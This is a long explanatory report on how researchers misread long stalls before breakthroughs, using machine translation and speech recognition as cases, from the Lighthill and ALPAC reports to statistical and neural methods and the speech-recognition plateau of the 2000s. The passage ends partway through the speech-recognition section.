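# How research communities misread long stalls before abrupt capability breakthroughs

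## What counts as a stall and what counts as a breakthrough

A research field may spend ten or twenty years making little visible progress on the problem its researchers care about most, and then solve much of it in three or four. Examples include machine translation, speech recognition and the board game Go in computing, and protein structure prediction in biology. In each case, well-informed people looked at the quiet years and concluded that the goal was distant or hopeless. Some had good reasons, and some quiet periods never end, so it is hard to tell a sound reading of the record from a mistaken one.

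A *stall* is a period of years in which the measure a field watches most closely hardly improves. The *turn* is the point at which that measure starts to improve much faster. Both definitions depend on the choice of measure. In speech recognition, researchers have long tested their systems on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. A fixed test like this, with fixed rules for scoring, is a *benchmark*. The field's *headline score*, the final number by which researchers and the public judge progress, is the word error rate. It counts the words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, as a share of the words spoken. *Intermediate scores* measure a component or a sub-task, such as how often a system identifies the right speech sound before it assembles any words. An intermediate score can improve for years while the headline score barely changes.

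Progress also has *inputs*, chiefly data, computing power and researchers' effort. Computing power is the amount of arithmetic that machines can do in a given time, and in practice at a price someone will pay. It matters a great deal for neural networks, the method behind most of the recent turns. A *neural network* is a program built from many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, combines the results and passes a number on to the next layer. *Training* sets the weights. A computer runs the network on many examples, compares each output with the right answer and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A large network needs so many examples and so much arithmetic that nearly the same design can fail in one decade and work in another.

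### Sizing a jump

In everyday use, a breakthrough is any result that changes what people in a field think is within reach, whatever the size of the jump. A *discontinuity* is a jump on some measure, sized in years of progress at the earlier rate. This report calculates that size using AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, which the research group wrote for its collection of abrupt changes in the history of technology. The method divides the improvement since the last data point by the earlier yearly rate, then subtracts the years that actually passed. The group classes discontinuities of at least ten years as substantial and those of at least a hundred years as large.

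Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 40 in 2000, 50 in 2010 and 51 in 2020, and a new system scores 61 in 2021. Before the stall, the score rose by one point a year. At that rate, the ten-point jump is ten years' progress, and subtracting the year that passed leaves a discontinuity of nine years, which is too small to report. During the stall, the score rose by 0.1 points a year, so the same jump is 100 years' progress and the discontinuity is 99 years. The average rate over both decades is 0.55 points a year, which gives a discontinuity of about 17 years.

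The three calculations use the same scores but different baselines. AI Impacts leaves the choice of baseline to the researcher, who judges where one trend ends and another begins. Its method doesn't count progress that only catches up with the earlier trend. If a century passes without progress and then all the progress expected over that century arrives at once, the discontinuity is zero. People who call a success sudden have usually taken the flat stretch just before it as the baseline, which gives the largest discontinuity.

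*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) gives an error rate of 19.3 per cent for a leading speech recognition system in 2000 and 8.0 per cent for IBM's own in 2015. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (2017) describes a "mid-2000s plateau" of around 15 per cent in between. If the plateau is placed at 2005, which is only a rough date, the error rate had been falling by about 0.9 percentage points a year before it. At that pace, it would have reached a little over 6 per cent by 2015. If it had kept shrinking by the same proportion each year, which is a fairer assumption for a number that cannot go below zero, it would have reached about 9 per cent. The actual 8.0 lies between the two. The change after the plateau was real, and it was dramatic for people who had worked through the plateau, but over fifteen years the field ended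 up roughly where its old trend pointed.

Other celebrated successes look similar. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts found no jump worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate in the results of AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image recognition contest in 2012, although it had only two years of contest data to compare. It also found no such jump in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, a period in which a program beat the human world champion. By contrast, nuclear weapons increased the energy an explosive releases for its weight by about seven thousand years' worth of earlier progress.

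### AI winters and the Lighthill report

An *AI winter* is a period in which money and interest drain out of artificial intelligence research. Some people were already using the phrase in 1984, when a panel met for the discussion later published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Drew McDermott of Yale opened it with a worst case, which he thought unlikely, in which every start-up fails, the big companies lose interest and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. A stall is a period of flat scores rather than a cut in inputs, but the two are easy to confuse because a stall can bring on a winter, which then prolongs the stall.

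The usual example is the *Lighthill Report* (1973). Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's view of AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. He approved of work on industrial automation and of computer models of the brain and mind, but saw little justification for the research meant to join the two. He labelled this research "Building Robots", and it included most attempts at general problem solving. The council published his survey with a rebuttal by the psychologist Stuart Sutherland and comments by three other scientists, but Lighthill's view prevailed, and British academic confidence in AI did not recover for almost a decade.

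The report's role in causing a winter is disputed. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council had steered its supposedly independent reviewer beforehand, so some of the pessimism came before the review. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh goes further and disputes the winter itself. Membership of the main American professional group for AI rose from 1,241 when the report came out to about 3,500 by mid-1978, when the winter should have been at its worst. Membership measures interest, not money, and Haigh accepts that a few elite laboratories may well have suffered. A later column in the same publication places the real winter after the 1980s boom in expert systems (programs built on rules drawn from human specialists) and describes it as a two-decade slump.

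### Three judgements

Lighthill's survey contains three separate judgements that people often treat as one: that a method has stopped improving, that a goal is far off, and that a goal is impossible.

Lighthill's case was strong given the methods of the day. Programs that reasoned by pure logic had to search through combinations of facts, and each added fact doubles the number of combinations. Ten facts allow 1,024 combinations, twenty allow about a million, and thirty about a billion, so a computer twice as fast can handle only one more fact in the same time. Lighthill called this the combinatorial explosion, and he was right that faster machines alone would not make it practical to try every combination.

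Lighthill also wrote that a general-purpose program that could solve problems as people do seemed "as remote as ever", and he reported a general view that systems able to learn and organise a large body of knowledge for themselves would not arrive in the twentieth century. Such a forecast needs more support than the failure of one method. It also needs some idea of what other methods might exist and how quickly data and computing power will grow. Lighthill declined to speculate past the year 2000, and within that limit he was right about general-purpose programs. He did worse on handwriting recognition, which he thought "completely out of reach". By the late 1990s, banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques.

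He came close to calling something impossible only once, when he suggested that the brain's capacity to organise itself "may actually be unattainable through ingenious software developments". A claim like that needs support from a proof or a law of nature, and even then people can read the law too widely. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives an example from physics. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, and physicists took the 1957 theory that explained them to rule out the effect above about 30 kelvin. In 1987 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at over 90 kelvin.

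Most of the misreadings in the cases that follow start from a correct judgement that a method has stopped improving and go on to claim that the goal is remote or unreachable. This is an easy mistake to make because the stalled method is often the only working one at the time, so its limits look like the limits of the problem. For example, the combinatorial explosion defeats a program that tries every combination, but that is no argument against a program that learns from examples which combinations to ignore. Lighthill applied this limit to learning programs too when he concluded, in his remarks on speech, that learning looked feasible only for a tiny vocabulary such as the ten digits, "such is the power of the combinatorial explosion".

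When many able people have worked on a problem for years with every tool they could think of, the stall is still evidence that the problem will not be solved soon. The strength of that evidence depends on what they tried and whether the inputs were growing during that time.

### The cases

The dates in the table are approximate, and a specialist could move most of them by a few years. Besides Lighthill, the pessimists are ALPAC (1966), a committee that advised US government agencies on machine translation; Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose book *Perceptrons* analysed the simplest neural networks; Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast whom a newspaper interviewed; and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist writing about deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers.

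| Field | Years of the stall | A dated pessimistic judgement | Date of the turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine translation | About 1960 to the late 1980s | 1966: ALPAC thinks quick success "very unlikely" | About 1990 with statistical methods; about 2015 with neural networks |
| Speech recognition | Mid-2000s to about 2010 | 1972: Lighthill calls spending on ordinary speech "wholly wasted" | Soon after 2010 |
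| Neural networks | 1969 to the mid-1980s; mid-1990s to about 2010 | 1969: Minsky and Papert suspect that adding layers will prove "sterile" | 1986; 2012 |
| Protein structure prediction | Early 2000s to about 2016 | None as well known | 2018 to 2020 |
| Go | 1990s to about 2006 | 1997: Hut says that victory over the best humans may take a hundred years | About 2006; then 2015–16, with the program AlphaGo |
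| Language models | Disputed; claims of a plateau in 2022 and 2024 | 2022: Marcus writes that deep learning is "hitting a wall" | No clear stall, so no turn |

Some rows in the table fit the scheme badly. Lighthill's verdict on speech recognition is three decades older than the plateau listed beside it, because the field stalled more than once. Hannun (2021), in *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030*, dates the field's remarkable improvement to the decade from 2010 and credits deep learning, but work on smaller vocabularies had made progress long before. In protein structure, the discouragement came more from the results of a contest held every two years than from any one person's prediction. The table includes language models as a check on the other rows, because people announced a plateau but the scores kept rising.

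Readers of such a table can make two opposite mistakes. They can dismiss a goal shortly before someone reaches it, in which case funders withdraw support from work that was about to succeed, and people who need to prepare for the success do not. They can also conclude that long stalls reliably end in breakthroughs, when almost every field in the table was included because it eventually succeeded. Problems that stayed stalled are mostly missing because they have no breakthrough to record. This bias, hindsight selection, also affects larger collections. AI Impacts picked its 38 trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, and it warns that the share in which it found one is at best a loose upper bound for technology in general.

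## How machine translation was judged by the methods of its day

Nearly every translation program of the 1950s and 1960s combined a bilingual dictionary with handwritten rules. The programs stopped improving well short of usable English, and critics had a good explanation: translators draw on their understanding of the subject, and the programs had none. Many people concluded that good translation needs something machines lack, and that belief outlived the programs by decades.

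### The 1954 demonstration

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in sentences, and the machine printed English versions almost at once. It used six rules and a vocabulary of 250 items. The historian John Hutchins (2004) explains each rule in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*. For example, the Russian stem *ugl-* can mean "angle" or "coal", so the program checked the ending and chose "angle" for *-a* and "coal" for *-ya*. Other rules swapped the order of two neighbouring words. No rule depended on anything beyond the adjacent words, and the demonstration included no questions or negative sentences.

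Newspapers reported a forecast by Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, that machines might translate in important fields within "five, perhaps three, years". One paper added that 100 rules would be enough to govern 20,000 words. Nothing in the experiment supported that estimate, which assumed eighty times the demonstration's vocabulary with only about seventeen times as many rules. The developers had written some of the dictionary codes to fit particular sentences. When Georgetown received a proper grant in 1956, its researchers examined the 1954 coding for a few months and abandoned it.

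The demonstration did raise money, though. In 1952 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was probably the only person who spent more than half his working time on machine translation. He estimated that by 1958 the equivalent of 200 to 250 people were working on it full-time, at a cost of about $3 million a year.

### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel gave those estimates in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), a survey he wrote after visiting most of the American research groups. He thought the groups had solved many problems, but only the easy ones. Many still aimed at fully automatic, high-quality translation, by which he meant unaided machine output as good as the work of an average qualified translator. He argued against that aim in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*.

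His example is a short story about a boy called John, who is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A *pen* can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and most languages have a different word for each. Grammar can't distinguish the two meanings, because both are nouns. Nearby words aren't enough either, because "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words, yet the pen is for writing in the first and is a playpen in the second. Readers understand which pen is meant because they know roughly how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are.

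When Bar-Hillel put this to colleagues, they asked why nobody could give the machine that knowledge. He replied that the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People know infinitely many facts, in a sense. Someone who knows that a room holds eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

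Most of this argument holds up. Translation does depend on knowledge of the world, and nobody has ever typed all of that knowledge into a computer. The argument's weakness is the assumption that somebody would have to. Bar-Hillel came close to seeing this himself when he wrote in the survey that he did not believe machines would ever translate consistently well unless their programs enabled them to learn.

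Bar-Hillel dismissed the form of learning that eventually worked. In a 1949 memorandum that started much of the research, Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation suggested that a machine could settle a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel called this a fallacy, arguing that it works only for an intelligent reader. He also objected to letting a program choose the most frequent translation, because the result would be smooth, grammatical and sometimes wrong, with no warning to the reader. That is still a fair complaint about translation software, but it describes a risk of using the method rather than a limit on how good the method can become.

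Bar-Hillel was inconsistent about how much he had shown. In the appendix, he says high-quality automatic translation is "out of the question for the foreseeable future", but in the survey he claims to have almost completely demonstrated that it is unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". His example, which he uses for both claims, supports only the first.

### What ALPAC measured

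In 1964, the National Academy of Sciences set up the ALPAC committee at the request of the agencies funding the research. It was chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who would write an equally sceptical letter about speech recognition in 1969. The other members who served to the end were John Carroll, a psychologist; Eric Hamp, a linguist; Alan Perlis, a computer scientist; and David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, who had both worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it.

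ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) treats translation as a service the government buys, and compares machines with people on quality, cost and speed. To measure quality, Carroll tested six translations of passages from a Russian book, three by people and three by machines. Eighteen Harvard students who knew no Russian and eighteen readers of Russian rated sentences from the translations on a nine-point scale, from hopelessly unintelligible to perfectly clear. No rater saw two versions of the same sentence. The table gives the students' average ratings and the committee's figures for cost and speed. *Post-editing* means a person corrects the machine's output.

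| | Human translation | Machine translation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clarity (1 to 9) | 7.36 to 8.30 | 4.73 to 5.72, unedited |
| Cost per 1,000 Russian words | $21.60 to $40 | About $36, post-edited |
| Delivery | 50 pages in 15 days from the fastest regular service | 109 days on average, post-edited |

Unedited output was much cheaper, at $7.63 per 1,000 words, but people took about twice as long to read it. At the salaries of the day, the extra time cost 80 cents per reader, so with eighteen readers it was no longer cheaper than the cheapest human service. In one agency, about nine translations in ten went to 175 readers.

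The committee also printed sample machine translations, including one from an article on space biology in which guinea pigs became "maritime piglets". It found no shortage of translators for machines to relieve. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month.

ALPAC therefore recommended spending to make human translation faster and cheaper, including through machine aids. It had been impressed by a West German military agency where a computer printed a glossary of the technical terms in each document. In a small trial there, translators took 66 per cent longer on average without the glossary and made a third fewer errors with it. The committee also wanted the government to support computational linguistics as a science, without expecting practical translation from it.

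### What people took from the report

Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, agrees that the committee was right to be sceptical about the systems of 1966. He faults it for comparing their output with sentences from the 1954 demonstration, which read better because the developers had built the program to translate those sentences. Two of the four systems whose output the committee printed were still prototypes. The committee also considered only the US government's need for translations from Russian, and so missed the demand from international business and from countries with several official languages.

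ALPAC never called machine translation impossible. It quoted Victor Yngve, who led the research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, although it was "anybody's guess" how soon. But for years after the report, Hutchins writes, an interest in machine translation was "almost shameful", and many scientists regarded the field as a proven failure.

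Substantial US government funding stopped for about twenty years. The committee had put the previous decade's spending at $20 million, a figure that critics repeated for years, but Hutchins thinks American translation research received closer to $12 or 13 million, because much of the rest was spent on computer equipment. He also shows that the cut was less sudden than is commonly believed. Georgetown had received no funding since 1963 and Harvard's project ended in 1964, while the University of Texas continued until 1975.

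People used rough translations anyway. The US Air Force installed Systran in 1970, and the European Commission followed in 1976, the year a Canadian program began translating weather reports (Hutchins, 2005, *The history of machine translation in a nutshell*). These programs still relied on dictionaries and rules. They succeeded where the language was narrow or readers would accept crude text to get it quickly.

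### IBM's statistical method

In 1987 a group at IBM that had spent fifteen years on speech recognition tried its methods on translation. It treated translation as a *noisy channel*, a term from the mathematics of communication for a line that garbles messages. The group pretended that a French writer had thought of each sentence in English and the channel had turned it into French. The computer's task was to recover the English original.

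Let F be the French sentence and E a possible English one. The program wants the E with the highest probability given F, written P(E | F). Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, turns this around:

P(E | F) = P(E) × P(F | E) / P(F)

P(F) is the same for every candidate, so the program can ignore it and pick the E with the largest P(E) × P(F | E). The first factor, the *language model*, measures how likely E is to occur in English. The second, the *translation model*, measures how likely E is to be translated as F.

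Suppose the French is *le chien noir*. The translation model, which is weak on word order, gives this phrase a probability of 0.02 if the English was "the dog black" and 0.01 if it was "the black dog". The language model gives "the dog black" a probability of 0.000001, because it is odd English, and "the black dog" 0.0001. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.00000002 for "the dog black" and 0.000001 for "the black dog", which scores fifty times higher even though neither model contains a rule about adjectives.

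Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, estimated translation probabilities from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which the law requires in both English and French. They extracted about three million pairs of matching sentences, but nothing in the text indicated which words matched. Their first experiment used 40,000 of the pairs and the 9,000 most common words in each language. The program started by treating every French word as an equally likely translation of every English one. It then repeatedly used its current probabilities to calculate how likely each way of matching the words was, and recounted the word pairs, giving more weight to the likelier matches. If *chien* often appears opposite "dog", its probability rises with each round, and the probabilities of other translations fall.

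After training, the program's most probable translations of "the" were *le* and *la*. For "hear" the most probable was *bravo*, because English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking ones shout "Bravo!" Nobody had programmed this convention into it. The system was still crude, because a model that matches single words and checks only their immediate neighbours cannot use the size of a toy box to translate "pen".

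Brown and colleagues noted that Weaver had proposed statistical methods in 1949 and that researchers had soon dropped the idea on theoretical grounds. They thought the real obstacles had been weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Frederick Jelinek, who led the group, quotes from an anonymous review of the paper it sent to the 1988 COLING conference, a major meeting on computational linguistics. The reviewer wrote that the field had "universally recognized" the statistical approach "as mistaken by 1950" and added, "The crude force of computers is not science." Jelinek calls this a rejection, but the conference proceedings include a paper by the group, *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation* (1988), so the reviewer's opinion does not seem to have prevailed.

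The reviewer treated a judgement about the methods and machines of 1950 as permanent. The IBM group estimated that computers had since become about 100,000 times faster.

### From phrases to neural networks

In the early 2000s, researchers improved the method by matching short phrases instead of single words, and phrase-based systems soon powered free translation websites. By the early 2010s, progress had slowed. The usual measure was BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of words it shares with a human translation. Rico Sennrich's *Neural Machine Translation: Breaking the Performance Plateau* (2016) tracked the University of Edinburgh's English-to-German systems on a fixed set of news texts. The phrase-based system's score rose only about one point between 2013 and 2016, to about 21.5.

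The new method used one neural network to convert the whole source sentence into numbers, from which a second network generated the translation word by word. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) reported a BLEU score of 34.8 from English to French, against 33.3 for a phrase-based system. The same year, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio added attention, which lets the network draw on the most relevant source words as it generates each word of the translation.

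On Sennrich's chart, the best score by any kind of system rose from about 20 in 2013 to 22 in 2015. A neural system scored about 19 in 2015, below the older kinds, but another reached nearly 25 in 2016. That was about three points above the 2015 best, or about three years' progress at the earlier pace. The gain took one year, so the discontinuity was only about two years by AI Impacts' measure.

Google tested the change on a larger scale. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, asked people fluent in both languages to rate translations of 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites on a scale from 0 to 6. From English to Spanish, the phrase-based system averaged 4.89, the neural one 5.43 and human translators 5.50. From Chinese to English, the averages were 3.69, 4.26 and 4.64. The neural system closed nearly 90% of the gap to human translators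 for English to Spanish and about 60% for Chinese to English. But these ratings were of single sentences, and Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) found that raters who saw no clear difference between human and machine translations when reading one sentence at a time preferred the human ones when reading whole documents.

General-purpose language models have since overtaken most specialised translation systems. In the 2024 round of the field's annual contest, one such model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was in the top group for nine of the eleven language pairs that people graded. The organisers of the 2025 round looked for harder texts because the old ones had become too easy. As of 2026, translating a Russian scientific article into readable English, the task that ALPAC examined, is routine and often free. Results are weaker for languages with little text to learn from. The models choose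 the right meaning of "pen" without a hand-written version of Bar-Hillel's encyclopedia, because they learn enough about boxes and playpens from their training text.

### Whether more money would have helped

IBM's paper appeared 24 years after ALPAC's report, and Google's neural system 50 years after it. Anyone who said in 1966 that good automatic translation was not coming soon was right for a generation. This is therefore mainly a case of long neglect, and how much harm the neglect did depends on what researchers could have done with the money.

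Machine translation researchers of the time could have paid to have a collection of text like IBM's typed in. The Air Force paid about $4.10 per 1,000 Russian words typed into its translation system. At that price, IBM's whole collection of some 200 million English and French words would have cost about $820,000, or 4 per cent of the spending that ALPAC counted. Typing it all at the Air Force's pace of 100,000 words a day would have taken eight or nine years, but the 40,000 sentence pairs in IBM's first experiment would have taken under a month.

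Computing power was a harder limit. If the 100,000-fold gain in speed between 1950 and 1990 came at a steady rate, a 1966 computer was about a thousand times slower than a 1990 one. A calculation that took a day in 1990 would have taken almost three years in 1966 and a few weeks in the late 1970s. More money for translation research would have done little to speed up hardware development, since ALPAC found that such research had played only a minor part in it.

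The countries that kept funding research offer a better test of whether more American money would have helped. Work continued in Canada, France and Germany after 1966, and Japan and the European Communities later funded large projects. Hutchins (1993) recalls in *Latest Developments in Machine Translation Technology* that in 1987 the field still relied mainly on approaches from the late 1970s. Most of the leading projects analysed sentences with hand-written rules. A larger American budget would probably have paid for more work of the same kind.

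In a letter printed with ALPAC's report, Pierce had proposed spending $2.5 to 3 million a year on computational linguistics at four or five centres, which was closer to what was needed. He wrote that small experiments had proved "seriously deceptive" and that the real problems appeared only with large grammars, dictionaries and collections of text. If some of that money had gone into matching texts in two languages and the statistical ideas that most specialists had dismissed, a crude version of IBM's system might have been possible about ten years earlier. The neural systems would still not have been possible until computers became faster.

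## How speech recognition came to be tuned around one method

In 1969, three years after ALPAC reported, its chairman John Pierce published a two-page letter, "Whither Speech Recognition?", in an acoustics journal. He told researchers that a machine able to transcribe ordinary speech was out of reach and that their experiments taught them little. The field recovered, and by the late 1980s most researchers had settled on one statistical method, which they improved for about twenty years. The improvements stopped shortly before 2010, when the rival methods still looked no better, and one critic wrongly concluded that the field itself was finished.

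### Counting wrong words

To calculate a word error rate, a scoring program lines up the machine's output with a correct transcript. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, runs the government's tests, and NIST's *ASR Metrics* gives the formula:

word error rate = (wrong words + missed words + added words) / words in the correct transcript

Suppose someone says "we can meet her at the station at nine tonight" and the machine prints "we can't meet her at station at nine or tonight". It has substituted "can't" for "can", dropped "the" and added "or". Three errors in ten spoken words give an error rate of 30 per cent. Each error counts equally, even though the missing "the" does no harm and the "can't" reverses the meaning. Added words can push the rate above 100 per cent.

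In NIST's (2000) results for telephone conversations, the best single system got 15.2 per cent of the words wrong, missed 7.7 per cent and added 2.5 per cent, for a total error rate of 25.4 per cent. Half of the test consisted of calls to family and friends, which are harder to recognise than Switchboard calls. On the Switchboard half alone, the lowest error rate was 19.3 per cent, the figure given earlier for 2000.

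### Pierce's letter and McCarthy's reply

Pierce mainly argued that people recognise speech by having a general sense of what a conversation is about and guessing the rest, rather than by identifying each sound. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015), an article named after Pierce's letter, repeats one of his examples, in which native speakers on a noisy train can follow a conversation that a foreigner with fluent English cannot. Pierce concluded that a general "phonetic typewriter" was "simply impossible" unless it had intelligence and a knowledge of language comparable to a native speaker's.

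Pierce also disliked the way researchers worked. *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (Church, 2007) highlights his complaint about pattern matching, in which a program finds the stored pattern closest to a sound without using any theory of speech. Pierce considered this an artful deception, but he accurately predicted that it was "apt to succeed better and more quickly than science".

Pierce was a senior manager at Bell Laboratories, and speech recognition research there stopped. Furui recalls that it resumed only some years later, when Fumitada Itakura arrived from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

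John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, drafted a reply in November 1969. He suspected that Pierce had really written for the research's funders. He conceded Pierce's central point, that typing out ordinary speech often requires understanding it, but gave four reasons to continue. Nobody yet knew how much English a machine could transcribe from sound and grammar alone. A rough phonetic transcript might be useful where a proper one was impossible. A program that took spoken commands could rule out those that made no sense. Research on meaning was also advancing, though even more slowly than research on speech, and could be combined with it later.

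McCarthy's point about how little anyone knew proved the most important. Programs with no understanding of a conversation eventually identified about 85 per cent of the words in casual telephone calls. He was also right about commands, since the first widely used systems let callers choose from a few expected answers. He was wrong to expect much help from research on semantics, because programs learned about language mainly from the statistics of large collections of text.

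Pierce was right that good transcription takes a great deal of knowledge about language, and current systems have it. Like Bar-Hillel, he gave no weight to the possibility that a machine might learn it by itself. His "unless" was accurate, but anyone who shared his view of what machines could learn would have taken him to mean simply "impossible".

The two men also disagreed about smaller matters.

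| Pierce in 1969 | McCarthy's answer | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keyboards work well enough; talking to a computer is like steering a car with reins | People talk four to ten times as fast as they type | Dictation found buyers in the 1990s, but most people still type |
| Programs get about 95 per cent right with small vocabularies, which has no sound economic use | Machines ten times faster and a few years' work could make spoken commands useful | McCarthy was right about the use and too early about the date |
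| Results are hard to interpret | True, because the field has no standards for experiments yet | Pierce was right; shared recordings and government tests later supplied the standards |
| Most researchers act like "mad inventors" and learn little | Most are learning about speech, and about programming for complicated conditions | The winning programs used little science of hearing, but speech research did produce search methods that lasted for decades |

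### The method that won

In 1971 a study group under the computer scientist Allen Newell recommended that programs draw on many kinds of knowledge, from acoustics to meaning. Hearsay, a program at Carnegie Mellon University, handled each kind of knowledge in a separate module and had the modules cooperate. Its successors there combined all this knowledge in a single statistical model. Reddy describes in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* how this simpler design prevailed, although linguists and AI researchers doubted that anything so crude could represent language.

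The design is the *hidden Markov model*. The computer measures the sound about a hundred times a second. Each measurement, or frame, records how strong the sound is at different pitches. The model treats a speech sound as a short series of states, such as the beginning, middle and end of an "s". The states are called hidden because the computer has only the frames and must infer the states from them. An *acoustic model* estimates how likely each state is to produce a given frame, usually by adding several bell curves (a *Gaussian mixture*). The program combines these estimates with those of a language model to search for the most probable words, using the same rule that IBM's speech group later applied to translation.

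The arithmetic assumes that frames are independent once the states are known. Wegmann and Gillick (2010), in *Why has (reasonably accurate) Automatic Speech Recognition been so hard to achieve?*, remark that everybody had always known this to be false. If a vowel lasts ten nearly identical frames, and each favours one word over another by two to one, the model multiplies the ten ratios and gets odds of 1,024 to 1, although the ten frames contain little more evidence than one.

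Engineers compensated by giving the language model extra weight. Wegmann and Gillick, who worked at the speech company Nuance, discovered how extensive such compensation was when they trained and tested a system on artificial speech that did obey the assumption. For this speech, the usual extra weight was a mistake. To their astonishment, a popular training technique still lowered the error rate, because it changed thousands of settings in the acoustic model to cancel the weight. Fixing the acoustic model in a real system without changing the weight could therefore have made the results worse.

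### Why better ideas raise the error rate

In *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, Bourlard (1995) argued that researchers were suppressing innovation by pursuing only what lowered the error rate. He developed the argument the next year with Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan. Researchers had tuned the leading systems for years, so almost any sufficiently new approach would perform worse at first. He gave examples of work that had proved useful after raising the error rate, in one case to 130 per cent.

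Hermansky and Morgan (2003), in *Show What You Know*, restate the idea as a function, error = F(P), where P stands for all the settings of a system. If F has a single valley, a laboratory can eventually reach the bottom by changing the settings a little at a time and keeping every change that lowers the error. If F has several valleys, the same procedure ends at the bottom of whichever one the laboratory started in. That point may be a *local minimum*, where every small change raises the error although a much better point exists elsewhere.

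For a small example, let P have only two parts, the features that summarise each frame and the acoustic model that interprets them. These error rates are invented:

| | Old acoustic model | New acoustic model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old features | 15% | 17% |
| New features | 18% | 11% |

A laboratory starts with an old acoustic model and old features, and its error rate is 15 per cent. It tries the new acoustic model with the old features, gets 17 per cent and drops the new model. It then tries the new features with the old model, gets 18 per cent and drops those too. It will stay at 15 per cent for as long as it changes one part at a time and insists on immediate improvement. Even a team that changes both parts together may get 16 per cent at first, because the new pair reaches 11 per cent only after the kind of tuning that the old pair has already had. A real system has far more than two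 parts, so a team is unlikely to change all the right ones at once by luck.

The features used in real systems had come to suit their acoustic models. Reddy notes that Gaussian mixtures did better when engineers reduced each frame of audio to a few processed numbers, even though this discarded information. Neural networks could use the fuller measurements, and researchers returned to these once networks had replaced Gaussian mixtures.

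Publication made the problem worse. Hermansky and Morgan found that the hypothesis in a typical volume of conference papers was almost always that performance would improve. As reviewers and editors, they had rarely seen anyone submit a paper reporting a plain failure, and they suspected that researchers were censoring themselves. They wanted researchers to publish well-designed experiments whatever the result, and to show where their own methods stopped working.

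The argument has an obvious weakness as a guide to choosing research. Most new methods that raise the error rate do so because they are bad, and F(P) gives no way to tell them from the promising ones. Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan also had a stake in the argument, since they were developing some of the approaches the field was neglecting. Still, their argument shows that a rival's poor score against a heavily tuned system is little evidence of how good the rival could become. To judge that, researchers need to compare the two methods after giving them similar data and effort.

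### The plateau in the government's tests

The error rate on telephone speech fell quickly just before it stalled. From 2002 to 2004, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded a large programme on transcription. *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006) reports that the best entrant in NIST's 2003 test had an error rate of 20.4 per cent, and that IBM's 2004 system reached 16.1 per cent on the same test. IBM trained its system on 2,100 hours of recorded speech, roughly ten times what had been available before. On a separate test for measuring progress, Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues (2005) reached 13.5 per cent in 2004, nearly a quarter below their result from the year before.

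NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists the last round of English telephone tests in October 2004. The series then turned to recordings of meetings. The official record for telephone calls therefore ends while the error rate was still falling, and the evidence for a plateau comes mostly from the laboratories.

Early in 2010, Wegmann and Gillick put speech recognisers' error rate on conversation at around 15 per cent. They attributed the previous decade's progress mainly to more data and better training of the same models, and thought these gains "may well have run their course". For human performance they cited Lippmann's 1997 survey, *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, which put human error on Switchboard at about 4 per cent, at a time when machines were getting around 40 per cent of the words wrong.

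Wegmann and Gillick suspected that the acoustic model was at fault, while some of their colleagues blamed the language model, which did not represent meaning. About ten years earlier, they and others had generated artificial speech from the hidden Markov model, so that it met all of the model's assumptions, and found that a recogniser made very few errors on it. Real speech was hard to recognise largely because it broke those assumptions. From this they could tell that the acoustic model had room to improve, and the breakthrough did come there within two years.

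### An obituary in May 2010

The journalist Robert Fortner read the same plateau differently in *Rest in Peas* (2010). He wrote that accuracy had "flat-lined in 2001" at about 80 per cent, that more data and computing power had made no difference, and that funders had withdrawn. He argued that the sound of speech did not carry enough information, even with the help of statistics from terabytes of text. He thought machines would first need something like human understanding, but speech recognition had been supposed to lead to that understanding, and neither had been achieved.

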